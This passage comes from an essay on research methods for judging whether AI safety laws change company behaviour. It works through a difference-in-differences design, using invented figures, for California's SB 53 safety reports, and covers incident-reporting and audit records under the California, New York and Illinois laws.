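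People may not remember or want to discuss the decisions that matter most. McNamara and colleagues first tried interviewing software engineering researchers about their own ethical decisions, but switched to invented scenarios after concluding that participants might not recall such decisions and might be uncomfortable discussing them face to face. Staff at AI companies have more to lose, since they may be bound by confidentiality agreements or fear for their jobs. Those who agree to talk have often left the company, and they may be more critical than those who stayed.

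Researchers should therefore ask about events, with questions such as "When did your team last change a release date, and who decided?" They can compare the answer with a colleague's version and with the published dates. People who want to sound responsible are likely to say yes to a general question such as "Does the framework influence your work?" Researchers should also ask what the team did before the framework existed, because otherwise they will learn only whether the team complies with it, not whether it changed what the team does.

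### A worked design: California's safety reports

Researchers can sometimes estimate a law's effect by comparing organisations it covers with others it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a good candidate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It requires a "large frontier developer" to write, follow and publish a framework for its most capable models (bill text published by CalMatters). It also requires transparency reports on individual models, covering topics such as capabilities, risk assessments and outside evaluations (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

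The design compares model releases. A release counts as a success if the developer published a safety report no later than the day the model came out. The covered group consists of the large developers, meaning those with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue one have lighter duties, so they belong in neither group. The "before" period is 2025 and the "after" period is 2026. The figures below are invented:

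| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Uncovered developers | 30% | 45% | +15 points |

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the law with 25 points. But uncovered developers improved by 15 points without it, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for safety reports. If covered developers would have improved by the same amount anyway, the effect of the law is

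(85 − 60) − (45 − 30) = 10 points.

This method is called difference-in-differences. Everything depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed in parallel, and there is more than one reasonable way to define that:

| Assumption about covered developers without the law | Their expected share in 2026 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same rise in points as uncovered developers | 75% | +10 points |
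| Same proportional rise in reports (by half) | 90% | −5 points |
| Same proportional fall in missing reports (by about a fifth) | 69% | +16 points |

The same data can make the law look helpful or slightly harmful, depending on which version of "parallel" researchers assume. They should choose the assumption before they see the results. They can also collect figures for 2023 and 2024 and check which version fitted the two groups before the law, though there were so few releases in those years that the check may not show which one fitted better.

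### What could go wrong with the estimate

The most serious threat is that very few companies are involved. With 40 releases in each of the four cells, the margin of error on the ten-point estimate would be about 28 points either way, so the data would be compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The true uncertainty is even larger, because releases from one company tend to resemble one another. If five covered companies each released eight models a year, one company that went from publishing no timely reports to publishing all of them would raise the group's share by 20 points. Researchers should report the results for each company and recalculate the estimate with each one left out in turn.

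Companies usually publish one safety report for the whole world, so researchers have to compare covered developers with uncovered ones rather than releases in California with releases elsewhere. But uncovered developers may copy covered ones because they expect to grow past the threshold or because customers now expect a report. If copying accounts for five of the 15 points by which uncovered developers improved, the law's effect on covered developers is 15 points, and the comparison underestimates it at ten.

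Covered developers may have changed their practice before the law took effect. On 9 July 2025 the bill's author announced that it would require public disclosures from the largest companies (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Suppose the 60 per cent for 2025 averages 50 per cent before the announcement and 70 per cent after it. If the uncovered developers stayed at 30 per cent throughout the year, using only the first half of 2025 as the baseline for 2026 would double the estimate from 10 to 20 points.

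But leaving out the second half of 2025 makes it harder to separate California's effect from Europe's. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and many of the same companies sell in Europe, so a rise that autumn could be due to California, Europe or both. One way to separate them is to compare the covered developers with developers subject to the European rules but not to California's. Such developers should exist, because the EU's extra safety duties begin at a lower computing threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. If they improved as much as the covered developers did, Europe is the more likely cause. There may be only a handful of them, which brings back the problem of small numbers.

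The California rules may also change during the study. In August 2026 OpenAI asked for amendments to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The "after" period should end before any new duty begins, and ideally before companies start preparing for it.

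Developers can also change what they count as a release. If a company calls a new model an update to an old one and publishes no report, the model drops out of the denominator and the company's share of releases with reports stays high. Researchers need their own rule for what counts as a new model, such as a new name or a rise in benchmark scores above a set amount.

Even a reliable ten-point effect would show only that the law made safety reports more punctual. A company could meet the deadline by publishing the results of tests it had always run. To find out whether the law changed testing or release decisions, researchers would need companies' internal records of when tests began and ended and which releases they delayed or cancelled as a result.

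### Records that the new laws create

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, 2025) and to give the state regular summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes New York's registration rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

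| Law | Status in early December 2026 | New record |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published frameworks and model reports, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Registration open, duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, in effect from the start of 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

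These records are much better evidence of conduct than what a company chooses to publish, because omissions can bring a fine. However, they are seriously limited for measuring the law's effect, because compulsory incident reporting began with the law and there is no comparable earlier data. A later rise in the number of reports could come from better reporting, as it could with federal agencies' AI inventories.

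New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, and many of the same companies will have to meet both. Researchers could also check whether each company notified California faster in 2027 than in 2026. A drop in notification time would suggest that the stricter deadline made companies work faster, but there would be no unaffected group to compare them with. Companies would probably also speed up somewhat with practice, even without New York's law.

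Outsiders may not be able to do this calculation. As enacted, SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, aggregated summaries every year from 2027. Totals without company names or dates can't be matched to a framework or a particular release. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One such choice is whether the office gives approved researchers access to dated reports, with a code in place of each company's name.

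Independent audits in Illinois could show whether companies kept many of the commitments that outside raters now have to mark as unverifiable. But an auditor who reports only on 2028 will measure compliance without showing whether the law changed what companies do. If auditors also examine records from 2025 and 2026, such as test logs and the minutes of release meetings, they can establish what each company did before the duty existed. Companies would have to keep those records from now on, and a state that wants to know whether its law worked could require this.
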